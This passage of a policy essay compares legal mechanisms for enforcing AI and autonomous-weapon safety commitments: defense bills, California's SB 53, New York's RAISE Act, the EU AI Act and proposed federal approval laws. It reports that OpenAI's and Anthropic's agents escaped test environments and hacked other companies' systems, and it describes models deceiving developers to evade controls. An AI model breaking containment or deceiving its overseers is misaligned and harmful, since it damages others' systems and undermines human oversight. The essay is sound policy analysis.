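If the tank-hunting drone hit a bus, investigators could use those records to check whether its software had mistaken the bus for a tank or had aimed at a tank and missed. The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone, but an officer who reports one may fear harming the program or losing a promotion. The repository's usefulness will depend largely on who can read it and whether people can safely report to it.

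Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona contributed a provision meant to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The committee's wording requires systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." This makes it harder to blame the software after an attack, but it doesn't specify how much a person must know about the attack beforehand.

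The committee's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would have the department "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and it includes a section creating a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command.

The House text is weaker because its proposed guidelines for planning and targeting software would be part of the department's own policy, which a later secretary could revise.

### A bill without a final text

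As of December 7, 2026, neither version was law, because disputes over other issues had held them up. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026) records that on July 14 a motion to start debating the bill got 50 votes to 46, short of the three-fifths it needed. Democrats were objecting to the war in Iran.

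The House passed its bill eight days later by 216 to 212, mostly along party lines, and Democrats raised the same objection. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House also arranged to attach a voter identification measure that had stalled in the Senate.

Government funding was due to run out on December 11. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began moving a shell bill that could carry both temporary funding and the defense bill. He said the defense bill was far enough along to pass if it could be attached to another bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). On December 7, senators were about to release their text, but House Republican leaders preferred to pass the funding alone and perhaps take up the defense bill the following week, according to Political Wire's *Thune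 Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026).

Nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether the review, the testing duties or the incident repository were still in the bills. If Congress doesn't finish before January 3, the bills lapse and the new Congress, with a Democratic House, will have to start again. For now, the senior review remains department policy.

### California's "follow your own framework" rule

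A voluntary framework becomes enforceable when a law requires the company to follow it. California did this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether their safeguards are adequate, protect unreleased model weights and manage the risks of using models internally. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The companies must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their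 assessments of internal use.

The law doesn't set a minimum standard for the safeguards. A framework that left nearly every decision to the chief executive's judgment might satisfy the law if it covered the required topics. The state could punish the company for skipping a test it had promised but not for promising too few tests.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, could send the attorney general its evidence but couldn't sue OpenAI under this law. A million dollars is trivial to a company that spends billions on computing. Executives would probably worry more about the publicity and about legal discovery, in which the state could obtain internal emails.

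SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. In one of the most important incidents of the year, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test and injured nobody. A lawyer could plausibly argue that SB 53 did not require the company to report it.

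The law also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also let employees report anonymously through an internal channel. But the law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as protected recipients, so it would not clearly have covered Tomek Korbak's dealings with METR before OpenAI dismissed him.

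Older laws can also give a company's promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, so a false statement about its safeguards now carries more legal risk. These cases are hard to win when the wording is as flexible as "sufficiently minimized," because the company can say it honestly thought it had done enough.

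### How New York lost its power to block

The original version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The amended law largely follows California's and no longer contains the ban on unreasonably risky releases. From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law has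 no whistleblower section, so employees would have to rely on New York's general protections.

The original ban had a weakness in that nobody could say exactly what risk was unreasonable, though the directive's signers work with standards just as vague, and courts regularly decide what is reasonable. The rewrite gave companies more certainty but removed the only clause that could have made a release illegal because the model was too dangerous.

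These state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A judge could strike them down or Congress could override them, though an executive order can't repeal them.

### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of what those companies have promised. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that sets out one way to comply, which includes giving regulators a safety framework and a report on each model.

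Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

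If, during talks with the Commission, a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding by formal decision. The company then can't quietly drop it in the next version of its framework.

A company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the release goes ahead even if the Commission is slow or unsure. A later recall can't retrieve copies of published weights. By contrast, a weapon under Pentagon review can't advance until the last official signs.

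The first test of these powers may come soon. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of December 4, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission was asking the two companies how they contained and tested their models. It also reported that some lawyers thought the law's research exemption covered such tests.

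The lawyers have a reasonable case. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. But the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions," and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world. The companies can reply that they never meant to test it there. If they win that argument, the EU's strongest powers would begin only at release, and OpenAI's worst known incident happened before then.

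### Approval before release

Members of Congress have proposed giving the US government similar or greater powers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

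Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the senior review of autonomous weapons, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials who were unsure about a model could wait for better evidence, whereas a regulator with only the power to block releases would have to find a danger and act on it in time. However, an overworked office could also delay harmless models.

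Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, although it includes a power to block. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

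A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, which goes well beyond a release review.

An outside regulator wouldn't lose revenue by refusing a model, so its judgment should be more independent than a chief executive's, but it would have its own interests. The administration that would appoint the regulator has already blacklisted Anthropic, and a federal judge found that it did so partly because of the company's public criticism. An official who must approve every release could punish a critic by delaying approval. Any approval law would therefore need deadlines, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court.

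### The powers side by side

The table separates what outsiders can learn from what they can do about it. "Outsiders" here means people who don't work for the department or company under review.

| Rule | See | Punish | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directive, with current reporting laws | Defense committees get reports and waiver notices | No outside penalty | Only if Congress passes a law or withholds money |
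| Operational testing law | Defense committees get the test director's report | No set penalty | Full-rate production waits for the test and report, but not for a good result |
| Coons-Reed bill (proposed) | Yearly report to the defense committees | No set penalty for skipping the review | One committee can veto certain exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and model reports, some reports to the state | Up to $1 million per violation | No power to stop a release |
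| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No power to stop a release |
| EU AI Act | Regulators can demand documents and test models | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can restrict or recall a model, but release needs no approval |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Government evaluations | Less important if approval comes first | Release needs approval |

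Outside bodies need to know about a problem before they can punish anyone or order a recall. California can't punish a company for skipping a test if nobody tells the attorney general, and the European Commission can't recall a model for a flaw it doesn't know about. Military secrecy makes problems with weapons harder for outsiders to discover, although the defense committees could examine classified files if they chose to.

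### Whether enforcement shrinks the promises

Critics of laws like SB 53 argue that if a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, it will make fewer of them, so that an ambitious voluntary policy might do more good than a cautious legal document. The incentive is real, and California has seen something similar. Since 2004 the state has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. Many companies responded with long, general policies that reserved wide rights to use the data. The law made companies more honest about their practices without making them collect less data.

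AI companies have begun to put their legal duties and their voluntary goals in separate documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI published a document on its legal duties in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project's complaint, although there is no evidence that the complaint prompted it. Separating the documents lets a company put its bolder promises in the one that is harder to enforce.

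Competition seems to explain why companies weakened their frameworks better than fear of fines does. They were doing so before any law like SB 53 was in force. OpenAI loosened its release rule in April 2025, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard that May. The critics' most obvious example is Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and its separate compliance document had already reduced the legal risk of keeping the promise.

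The objection is strongest against laws that enforce only what a company chooses to write. It is much weaker against the EU's rule, because a company that promised nothing would still have to assess and reduce the risks. California could keep its system and add a few minimum requirements, such as a full set of safety tests before any large-scale internal use. A company then couldn't avoid the tests by leaving them out of its framework.
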